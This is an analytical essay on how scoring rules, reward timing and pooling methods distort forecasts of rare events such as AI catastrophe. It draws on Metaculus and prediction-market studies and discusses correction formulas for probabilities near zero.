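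Researchers need events with known probabilities to learn which question format gives accurate answers. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events with low and moderate probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking work better than others. Such tests could reveal a general tendency to overstate one-in-a-million risks. They would be less useful for detecting whether people dismiss a risk, since nobody doubts that lightning kills people. To detect dismissal, Morris suggests using simulated worlds in which researchers know the true probabilities.

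Real events could also help, if forecasters gave probabilities for many things that had never happened before. Suppose they gave 1,000 such events, all unrelated, a 0.1% chance each. If the forecasts were right, about one should happen. If ten did, the forecasters would have been underestimating unprecedented events, which would be a reason to raise their estimates for AI. If none did, the result would be hard to interpret, because that could easily happen even if every forecast were exactly right.

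## How scoring rules and deadlines shift forecasts

Most forecasting platforms use proper scoring rules to reward honest answers. But for a rare event like an AI catastrophe, a badly wrong number lowers a forecaster's expected score very little. The timing of the reward can also make a dishonest answer more rewarding than an honest one.

### Errors that cost almost nothing

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and 0.98 if it does.

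The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better. The same 1% forecast scores −0.01 if nothing happens and −4.6 if the event happens.

Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and someone reports *g*. On average, the error worsens their Brier score by (*g* − *p*)² and their log score by

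*p* ln(*p*/*g*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *g*)).

| True chance | Forecast | Average Brier cost | Average log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% when the true risk is 0.1% adds less than a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, it adds about a third as much.

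Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, calculate how many forecasts it would take to detect that someone overstates small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Much of this comes from their assumption that the two people forecast different events, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone answers. About 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%.

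The log score penalizes a forecast more for being too low than for being too high. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% would expect the best score from forecasting the average, 0.37%. This is well above the middle figure, but it is the probability that their beliefs imply. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in arguing that forecasters who are unsure of the right figure should choose the higher end of their range. The log score leads forecasters to overstate the risk only if fear of a terrible score pushes them above their average.

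Some sites also set a minimum probability. The lowest answer Metaculus permits is 0.1%, according to its *Scores FAQ*, and Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that the public site Good Judgment Open accepts only whole percentages.

Forecasters may also have little reason to correct a crowd forecast that is too high. Suppose the crowd forecast is 5% and one person knows the event is impossible. Entering zero would beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, while Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more. On a site that ranks people by their average advantage over the crowd, answering would lower a good forecaster's average, so they would do better to skip the question.

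Prizes for the top few places can reward overstatement. If everyone else says 1%, a person who says 20% scores slightly worse if nothing happens but probably wins the contest if the event occurs. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulation of a five-question contest with 30 other players, a perfectly informed forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% when distorting two answers. The gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared in contests with ten or more questions.

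### Rewards that arrive early

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that impatience can spoil any proper scoring rule. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three series by one game to none, and a forecaster has to give the probability that she wins the series. Alice can win in game two or game three, but her opponent can win only in game three. The forecaster gets a score as soon as the series ends, and values a reward after game two at 1 + *r* times the same reward after game three. The answer with the best expected value is then

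*G* = (*p* + *er*)/(1 + *er*),

where *p* is the true chance that Alice wins the series and *e* is the chance that she wins it in game two. If each game is a coin flip, *p* is 75% and *e* is 50%. With *r* at 10%, the forecaster should say 76.2%. The honest answer is best only if *r* or *e* is zero. If the question were whether Alice's opponent will win, the same forecaster should go too low.

The same result is easier to apply to rare events when it is written in odds. The best answer is the true odds times the average value of a reward if the event happens, divided by the value of a reward if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, and discounts future rewards by 4% a year. If people survive to hand out the rewards, a reward for predicting the catastrophe is worth on average 5.9 times as much as a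 reward paid in 2100, so the forecaster's best answer is about 11%.

Good Judgment Open's scoring rule produced a still larger distortion, even for patient forecasters, because it averaged a person's Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves No. Forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. Because those forecasts count 26 times as much if the event happens, a person who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those weeks. Someone who believes 1% does best by reporting 21%.

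In October 2016, Metaculus changed how it scores questions that resolve early (Metaculus, *New scoring system*, 2016). It now averages scores over the full scheduled period and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. This removes the distortion that Sempere and Lawsen describe, but impatient forecasters still get their points sooner if the event happens early.

At least one forecaster has admitted to thinking this way. On a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook, he commented that he would get many points if it did. A No resolution could probably come only five years later, when he expected not to care about his score.

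### Fixed-date and any-time questions on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory on 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which they sorted by hand. The answers to 775 of them would be known on a fixed date, such as control of the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were about events that could happen at any time before a deadline but couldn't be ruled out until it passed, such as Emmanuel Macron dissolving the French parliament before his term ended. Under their theory, impatience should raise forecasts only in this second group.

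One study looked at 202 people who had each made at least 80 forecasts about fixed-date events and at least 80 about any-time events. Among events they gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date ones happened, compared with 17.1% of the any-time ones.

The two sets of questions cover different subjects, since elections have fixed dates and technological advances don't. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance 80 topics and compared each person's any-time forecasts with their fixed-date ones. The difference was still statistically significant. They say these adjustments hardly affected it, but on their fitted lines the gap at a forecast of 25% shrinks from about five percentage points to about two. The gap is larger for likely events. On the adjusted lines, events that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of 79% if they could happen at any time and 70% if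 they had a fixed date.

The gap closes at a forecast of about 7%, where the fitted lines cross, and below that the any-time forecasts are, if anything, slightly less overstated. In theory, the proportional error should be largest for rare events. But a straight line fitted to forecasts between 1% and 99% is unreliable near 1%, so the data neither confirm nor rule out a large proportional error for rare events.

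### Impatience or a mistaken belief

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that forecasters may simply expect any-time events to happen sooner than they do, which would look the same as impatience. The difference matters for AI because this mistaken belief would affect every kind of forecast, including unpaid, anonymous surveys, which impatience about rewards can't affect.

Hoga and Lehmann's evidence for impatience comes from 197 questions with the opposite incentive, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Germany could be knocked out early but could win only in the final, so an impatient forecaster has an incentive to forecast too low a probability. Forecasts on these questions were lower than fixed-date forecasts for events that happened equally often, although the pattern was less clear. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would change direction with the wording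 of the question.

However, a mistaken belief that decisive news will come soon would do that. People who held it would overrate both Macron's chance of dissolving parliament and Germany's chance of an early exit. The subject matter could also explain some of the difference, since most of the 197 questions are about competitions.

If impatience were the only cause of the adjusted gap, forecasters would have to value an early reward about 15% more than one at the deadline when their forecast is 25%, and about 50% more when it is 75%. Those are steep discounts for a median forecast horizon of only 118 days. People may discount points on a website more heavily than savings, but a mistaken belief about timing seems likely to explain at least part of the gap.

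The gap was also smaller in later forecasts. At a forecast of 50%, it was about five points for each person's first forecast on a question and about three for their last. Under both explanations, the gap should shrink over time because less time remains for the event to happen early. An experiment could distinguish between them by paying some forecasters as soon as the event happens and others only at the deadline. If both groups overstated the event's probability equally, impatience would not be the cause.

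### Extinction and unscored questions

Questions about extinction reverse the incentive, for much the same reason that extinction makes a Yes contract worthless. No forecaster would survive to collect points for predicting it, so forecasters maximize their expected score by entering the lowest probability the site allows.

A commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a Metaculus user who half-jokingly recommended this strategy for a question about extinction by 2100. Another commenter replied that by then the user would almost certainly be dead or Metaculus would be gone, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. A third estimated a chance of around one in 10,000 that the user would be alive, find Metaculus still running and care about the result.

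That reply seems right for distant deadlines, but the commenter who made it worried that the strategy might tempt people when deadlines are nearer. The Metaculus question *human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, and we can't tell what it would be without the incentive. Metaculus users haven't simply entered the minimum on AI questions, though. In September 2023, their forecasts, weighted by track record, gave a 3.39% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 95% of humanity by 2100. Some people could survive such a disaster, so the incentive to forecast low is weaker than for complete extinction.

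For a catastrophe that might leave survivors, impatience and the lack of scoring after extinction push forecasts in opposite directions. If 60% of AI catastrophes ended all scoring, the factor of 5.9 in the earlier example would fall to 2.4, and a person who believed 2% should answer 4.6%. Forecasters would have an incentive to understate the risk only if more than about 83% of catastrophes ended scoring.

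A site can remove both incentives by not scoring the question. Good Judgment Open told forecasters that their answers to *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) would not be scored. But people who expect no score may put in less effort.

### Predicting other forecasters

Organizers can score forecasts without waiting for the outcome by rewarding people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and scoring each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends pairing every long-run question with a prediction of other forecasters' answers, so that people get feedback within days instead of decades.

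The method works only if trying to find the truth is the best way to guess what others will say. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Whichever answer they share, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if everyone knows that one of them will do the serious work, and expects that work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

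The assumption that careful work leads forecasters to the same number is doubtful for AI extinction. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Under such a rule, a person who privately believes 0.01% but expects the other team to say 0.4% scores best by answering 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an easy number to copy.

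The main experiment is encouraging, but it tested an easier task than forecasting AI catastrophe. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people answer ten questions about matters such as oil prices, the weather and COVID cases at the end of the month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that it would not be scored. They measured errors in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, with lower numbers better. The median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy.

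The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the outcome, than to two teams predicting each other. No panel forecasting AI extinction can ever be scored against the truth. The experiment also asked about quantities rather than rare events, so it provides no evidence that the method gets people to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

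### Fixed dates and early warning signs

To counter impatience, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether an event will have happened by a set date and hold back every reward until then. They also consider making later rewards larger, but someone who discounts by 4% a year would need a reward 18 times as large in 2100 as today, and organizers don't know each person's discount rate. Correcting the forecasts afterward would require knowing how much people had distorted them.

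Fixed dates work best when they are close, but the chance of a rare event by a close date may be too small for a forecasting platform to accept. A 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.03% a year. Metaculus would not accept an answer below 0.1%. If forecasters entered that minimum every year, their answers would add up to a 7% chance by 2100.

Short-run indicators avoid such tiny numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking about several early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs. In their example, experts in 2015 chose three signs for a scenario in which AI displaces many white-collar workers by about 2040. Forecasters can be scored on the signs within a few years.

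But scoring forecasts of warning signs doesn't test how strongly each sign is related to the catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning sign a 20% chance, and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% if the sign appears and 0.1% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.28%. Scores over many similar signs could show whether 20% was reasonable. If the 1% should have been 0.2%, the overall forecast should have been 0.12%, but the forecaster's score on the warning sign would be the same.

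## How averaging methods change a small probability

Even if every forecaster reports an honest belief, somebody has to combine the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Four common ways of pooling these forecasts give results that differ by a factor of about 1,300:

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.2% |
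| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.006% |

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by five, and the median is the middle answer. To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the natural logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer. Here the log odds are −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, and their average is −4.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74%.

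Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number above one. For example, doubling log odds of −4.90 (about 0.74%) gives −9.80 (about 0.006%).

The choice of averaging method matters less when forecasts are closer together. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for AI extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The arithmetic mean of these two medians is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.1%. If traders have logarithmic utility, a market price is also an average of their forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has.

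### Mean, median and geometric mean

Suppose each of the five forecasters has a different model of the world, exactly one model is right, and all five are equally likely to be right. The chance of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of their forecasts, 7.2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is exactly correct here if each forecast is weighted by the chance that its model is right. Because the most worried forecaster has a one-in-five chance of being right, the risk is at least 6%, whatever the others forecast.

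The drawback of the mean is that one person's forecast supplies 83% of the total. If that person misread the question, the mean mostly reflects the mistake. A very confident skeptic has almost no influence on it. If the lowest forecast fell from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean would still be 7.2%, while the geometric mean would drop from 0.74% to 0.30%.

The median would stay at 1% even if the highest answer were 99% or the lowest were zero. This protects it from careless answers, but also prevents extreme answers based on good evidence from moving it. The median can also change abruptly when more people join. If five newcomers all said 0.01%, the median would fall to 0.01%, the mean would halve to 3.6%, and the geometric mean would fall to 0.09%.

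Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds, and the geometric mean of odds is consistent with this. Suppose researchers discover something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each person's odds should rise tenfold, so the geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold, which raises the pooled probability from 0.74% to 6.9%. The result is the same whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the result is 25% if each person updates first and 44% if the analyst pools first.

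*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling gives the same probability a Bayesian would reach after learning everyone's opinions. When forecasters share a starting probability, the arithmetic mean does so only in trivial cases.

A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero. An analyst pooling the 2022 tournament's forecasts this way would first have to replace the seven zeros for AI extinction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) changed every zero to 1% in their study of geopolitical forecasts, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. In the five-forecaster example, that rule would absurdly raise the pooled forecast from 0.74% to 1.8% if the lowest forecaster said zero instead of 0.01%.

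### The case for extremizing

Baron, Mellers and colleagues argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that averages tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that errors near zero can be larger upward than downward, which raises the mean but not the median. The other reason, which affects all three averages, is that people who know they have seen only part of the evidence give answers closer to 50%. The average of those answers is also too close to 50% if the group as a whole has seen enough evidence to be confident.

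*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each correctly concludes that there is a two in three chance that it is the two-headed coin. The best combined forecast is also two in three if they watched the same flip, but four in five if they watched different flips.

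The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both. The analyst also needs to know how much evidence the forecasters share. In the paper's model, a pooled forecast needs no extremizing when all the forecasters use the same information, and it needs more extremizing as their information diverges.

The coin example also starts from a 50% chance, which few people would choose as a starting point for AI catastrophe. When the starting probability is low, independent evidence can require a correction in the opposite direction. Suppose two forecasters both start at 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 10, so both together multiply them by about 100, and the combined forecast should be about 9%. Doubling the log odds of 1% instead gives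 0.01%, which is about 900 times too low. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes this error as double-counting the prior, the probability the forecasters started from.

The remedy is to extremize away from the starting probability. If ℓ is the average log odds of the forecasts, ℓ₀ the log odds of the starting probability and *d* the extremizing factor, the new log odds are

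ℓ₀ + *d*(ℓ − ℓ₀).

For the five forecasters, with *d* = 2, the results are:

| Starting probability | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% |

Extremizing therefore lowers the forecast if the starting probability is above 0.74% and raises it if it is below. Analysts can take a starting probability for elections or wars from past events, but for AI catastrophe they would have to choose one, and that choice could change the resulting forecast almost a thousandfold.

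### Tests on resolved questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*) tested a formula that averages forecasts' log odds and then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%. The formula was more accurate than several widely used rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These results give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better in both columns:

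| Pooling rule | Brier score | Log score, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean reduced the Brier score by about 5%, and the last rule reduced it by 13%. Both extremized rules benefited somewhat from using the questions' outcomes. Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 because it gave nearly the best log score on these questions, and 36% was the share of them that resolved Yes.

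The last rule uses a factor that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. The factor comes from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who looked for the one with the best worst-case accuracy when each additional forecast adds less information than the one before. Neyman told Sevilla that it wasn't clear what a starting probability means for such forecasts, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

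Because 36% of the events happened, few of these questions can have been about one-in-a-thousand risks. The script that Sevilla adapted also covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so two of the five forecasters in the example could not have entered their answers.

Adding questions about rare events to such a test might not help much. With 100 questions whose true chance was 0.1%, probably none of the events would happen, and a rule that lowered every forecast to 0.001% would then score better than one that gave the correct 0.1%.

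Tests with moderate probabilities can also understate the harm from using the wrong average. Tammet and colleagues simulated forecasters with rival models, a case in which the arithmetic mean is correct. Using the geometric mean instead worsened the base-2 log score by only 0.002 bits per forecast. In the five-forecaster example, the same mistake would worsen it by about 0.15 bits, over 70 times as much.

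Satopää and colleagues (2022) used four years of geopolitical forecasts to study why pooling helps. For untrained people working alone, averaging probabilities reduced the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Canceling out random errors lowered the score by 0.07, but averaging also moved forecasts toward 50% and lost information, which raised it by 0.02. Averaging on a scale similar to log odds avoided most of that increase. A more complex method that extremizes did best overall, but did worse than the simpler average when nearly all the forecasters belonged to the same team and shared information.

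That study covered only questions open for 180 days or less. It still gives a reason for caution about extremizing forecasts of distant events, because the researchers think forecasters are unlikely to have much private information so far ahead. Extremizing helped with the study's longer-range questions mainly because individual forecasts were too close to 50%.

Some forecasts need the opposite correction. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) studied European Central Bank surveys in which professional economists assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. They calculated, with hindsight, the factor that would have made each person's forecasts most accurate. The median factor was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment, so most of those forecasts were too confident and needed moving toward an even spread.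 For growth it was 1.05. They also cite Baron and colleagues' finding that experts' forecasts need less extremizing than other people's, and that medians need less than means do. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe are often medians of experts' answers.

### Recalibrating pooled AI forecasts

Developers of AI forecasting systems face the same choices, because a language model often gives different answers when it forecasts the same event several times. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their system ten times per question on a benchmark of real events. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean, median and trimmed mean of the ten all scored about 0.114.

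Multiplying the log odds of the mean by √3 improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (nearly 6%). Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Scaling the log odds also improved superforecasters' answers on the same benchmark, and the best factor was 1.72.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The Brier score hardly responds to small changes to forecasts near zero, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether √3 is right for very small probabilities.

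Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to forecasts from a newer system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the Brier score became 1.7% worse. The correction also made related forecasts less consistent with each other. For example, if exactly one of five outcomes must happen and each has a 20% forecast, extremizing away from 50% by √3 turns each 20% into 8.3%, and the total falls from 100% to 42%. Han and Budescu's method avoids part of this problem by extremizing away from an even split, which here is 20%.

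Developers can instead fit the correction to resolved questions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), this reduced the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.129. Developers can't do this for AI extinction, because no question about it can resolve Yes.

### Which assumptions fit AI catastrophe

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have little private information that would justify extremizing their combined forecast. Participants in the 2022 tournament worked from the same background material and discussed it for months, and most arguments about AI risk are public, so they mostly had the same evidence. Even employees of AI companies have little private information about events decades away.

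The other possible justification for extremizing is that people's answers drift toward 50%. In Zihlmann's formula, a 4% weight on 50% turns a belief of 0.1% into an answer of 2.1%. Multiplying the log odds of that answer by √3 gives 0.13%, close to the actual belief, while doubling them gives 0.05%, which is too low. But if the person really believes 2.1% and is right, multiplying by √3 makes the forecast 16 times too low.

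Extremizing can also do harm when the original forecast really is too high. Applied to a pooled forecast of 1%, a factor of √3 gives 0.035%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the probability that the evidence supports:

| Probability the evidence supports | Error of the 1% forecast | Error after extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 33 times too high | 1.2 times too high |
| 0.1% | 10 times too high | 3 times too low |
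| 0.5% | 2 times too high | 14 times too low |
| 1% | None | 29 times too low |
| 3% | 3 times too low | 86 times too low |

In relative terms, extremizing helps here only if the right figure is below about 0.19%, meaning the original forecast was more than five times too high. In percentage points, the threshold is about 0.5%. Before extremizing a forecast, the analyst therefore needs some idea of how much too high it is, not just that it is probably too high.

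Extremizing the tournament's medians for AI extinction by a factor of √3 would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.0065% and the AI experts' 3% to 0.24%. The experts' median would then be 37 times the superforecasters', up from 8 times. Such a large correction is hard to justify because the two groups had already seen each other's arguments.

The arithmetic mean fits the AI debate better in one respect, because much of the disagreement is about which model of the world is right. If one forecaster expects AI systems to remain controllable and another expects them to seek power, the truth may not lie between their models, and the arithmetic mean preserves the chance that the second forecaster is right.

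But people's forecasts may already allow for the possibility that others are right. A forecaster whose own model implies a 60% risk might lower that to 30% for this reason, and the 30% is then no longer the prediction of a single model. The equal weights are also questionable, because the number of people who hold a view depends on whom the organizers invited. If the most worried forecaster in the example has a 2% chance of being right instead of 20%, and the other four split the remaining 98% equally, the weighted mean falls from 7.2% to 2.1%.

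## Whether past records can correct a forecast of AI catastrophe

No method of averaging can remove an error that most forecasters share. One proposed remedy is to measure how much people overstate the probability of unlikely events on questions with known answers, and then reduce forecasts of AI catastrophe accordingly. Researchers have published formulas that could do this, but they give widely different results for probabilities near zero, and one gives a negative probability.

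### Two correction formulas

For Metaculus events that could happen at any time before a deadline, as an AI catastrophe could, the adjusted line from Hoga and Lehmann is

frequency = −0.041 + 0.9375 × forecast.

The line corrects a forecast of 50% to a frequency of about 43%, which is believable, but it corrects 2% to −2.2%. It gives a negative frequency for every forecast below about 4.4%, including both groups' medians for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament. The line for events with a fixed date also gives negative frequencies for forecasts below about 4.8%.

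The line is unreliable for probabilities this close to zero, where an error of a few percentage points is larger than the forecast. Rounding the negative results up to zero would mean treating an AI catastrophe as impossible, which no record of short-term forecasts could establish. Hoga and Lehmann also expect the distortion to be larger for distant events, and few of their forecasts were for events more than a year away.

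Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, uses a formula from the pricing of catastrophe bonds that always stays between zero and 100%:

price = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + λ).

Here Φ turns a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, into the share of the curve to its left, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. A true chance of 0.1% sits at −3.09. Yang estimated λ at 0.183 from 290,730 contracts and questions on six platforms. Adding this to −3.09 gives −2.91, or 0.18%, so an event with a 0.1% chance would trade near 0.18 cents. A price of 2 cents corresponds to a true chance of about 1.3%.

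This looks more sensible, but the result depends on how the contract is worded. A positive λ raises every price, so an event with a 90% chance would trade at 92.8 cents. Yang's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a submission to the CFTC, says that prices understate the chance of likely events when λ is positive, but the formula implies the opposite. Suppose the contract pays if there is no catastrophe, and the true chance of catastrophe is still 0.1%. The formula then raises the price from 99.9 to about 99.95 cents, which implies a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. The market would therefore understate the risk, whereas it would overstate it if the contract paid out on a catastrophe.

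The shape of the curve also matters, because two curves that agree almost perfectly where there is plenty of data can differ by a factor of more than four where there is none. At a true chance of 1%, Yang's formula and the weighting curve fitted to racetrack data both give 1.6%. At 0.1%, they give 0.18% and 0.25%, respectively. For a one-in-a-million event, they give 2.4 in a million and 11 in a million.

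The *Comment* reports that Yang's formula fits better than Kahneman and Tversky's weighting curve, by 14.9 points on a standard measure of fit. But 93% of the sample comes from Kalshi, where no contract trades below 1 cent, so a better overall fit can't show which curve is right at 0.1%.

### Which record to use

An analyst also has to decide whose past errors to correct for. The table applies several published corrections to a forecast of 2%. The figures from Le use only the slope and assume that the constant *a* is zero:

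| Source of the correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, any-time events (Hoga and Lehmann) | −2.2% |
| Kalshi politics, over a month ahead (Le) | 0.12% |
| Good Judgment (Yang) | 0.43% |
| Metaculus (Yang) | 0.96% |
| Kalshi, all subjects (Yang) | 1.3% |
| Kalshi entertainment, over a month ahead (Le) | 2.3% |
| Manifold (Yang) | 3.3% |

Even the two corrections from Metaculus differ, with one giving a negative number and the other about 1%. The last two corrections raise the forecast. Yang's λ for Manifold is −0.218, which means prices there were too low.

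In the *Comment*, Yang argues that this reversal on a play-money site suggests that compensation for risk, not misjudgment, is an important cause of overpricing in real-money markets. Results from other platforms count against that explanation. Forecasters on Metaculus, Good Judgment and INFER don't buy contracts, yet λ was higher there (0.287, 0.570 and 0.635, respectively) than on Kalshi (0.187). In *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, Yang is more cautious, noting that the platforms also differ in their users, subjects and trading systems.

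λ also varies within a platform. Yang found that it was close to zero in the most heavily traded markets, larger in contracts with longer to run, and largest for prices near 50%. For a contract on AI extinction by 2100, thin trading and the long time to run suggest a high λ, but a price far from 50% suggests a low one.

Corrections don't carry over well to new subjects. When Le left one subject out and tried to predict its slopes from the others, the predictions were poor, and none of Le's six subjects is AI. Even a correction fitted to a single subject may not help, since *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* reports no statistically significant gain from simple recalibration. In the Polymarket data of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, weather longshots lost 25% on the average contract but gained 25% per dollar spent, so the direction of a correction for weather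 would depend on whether the analyst averages over contracts or dollars.

This is a form of the reference-class problem, which arises whenever someone estimates a probability from past cases and has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the problem is more severe for some forecasts than others. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% with a different choice of past drivers, but that is accurate enough for the insurer. Choosing similar cases is harder for geopolitical events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

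People have suggested estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by comparison with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Records of small events can help estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe if a theory links the two, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones relies on physics as well as on a fitted curve. No comparable theory links small AI incidents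 to a catastrophe.

However, correcting for bias requires less similarity between events than using a base rate does. A correction learned from elections could apply to AI extinction if forecasters make the same mistake about both, even though the events are different. For example, if someone always writes 1% when they mean "almost impossible", their answers to unrelated questions could reveal it. This is the best argument for borrowing a correction, but it would be more convincing if the measured bias were similar across subjects. On Polymarket, the bias appears in politics but not in sports.

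### How many outcomes a correction needs

It would be better to measure the bias directly, using AI questions with very low forecasts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI contracts priced at 1 cent pay out 1% of the time or only 0.5%. Out of 2,600 independent contracts, about 26 should pay out at the higher rate and 13 at the lower. Seeing 16 or fewer payouts would be good evidence against the 1% rate, because that would happen only about one time in 40 if the rate were 1%. It would happen about four times in five if the rate were 0.5%.

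Detecting a smaller error takes much more data. If the true rate is 0.8%, which would imply about the same relative overpricing that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found per dollar, the same test needs around 18,000 contracts.

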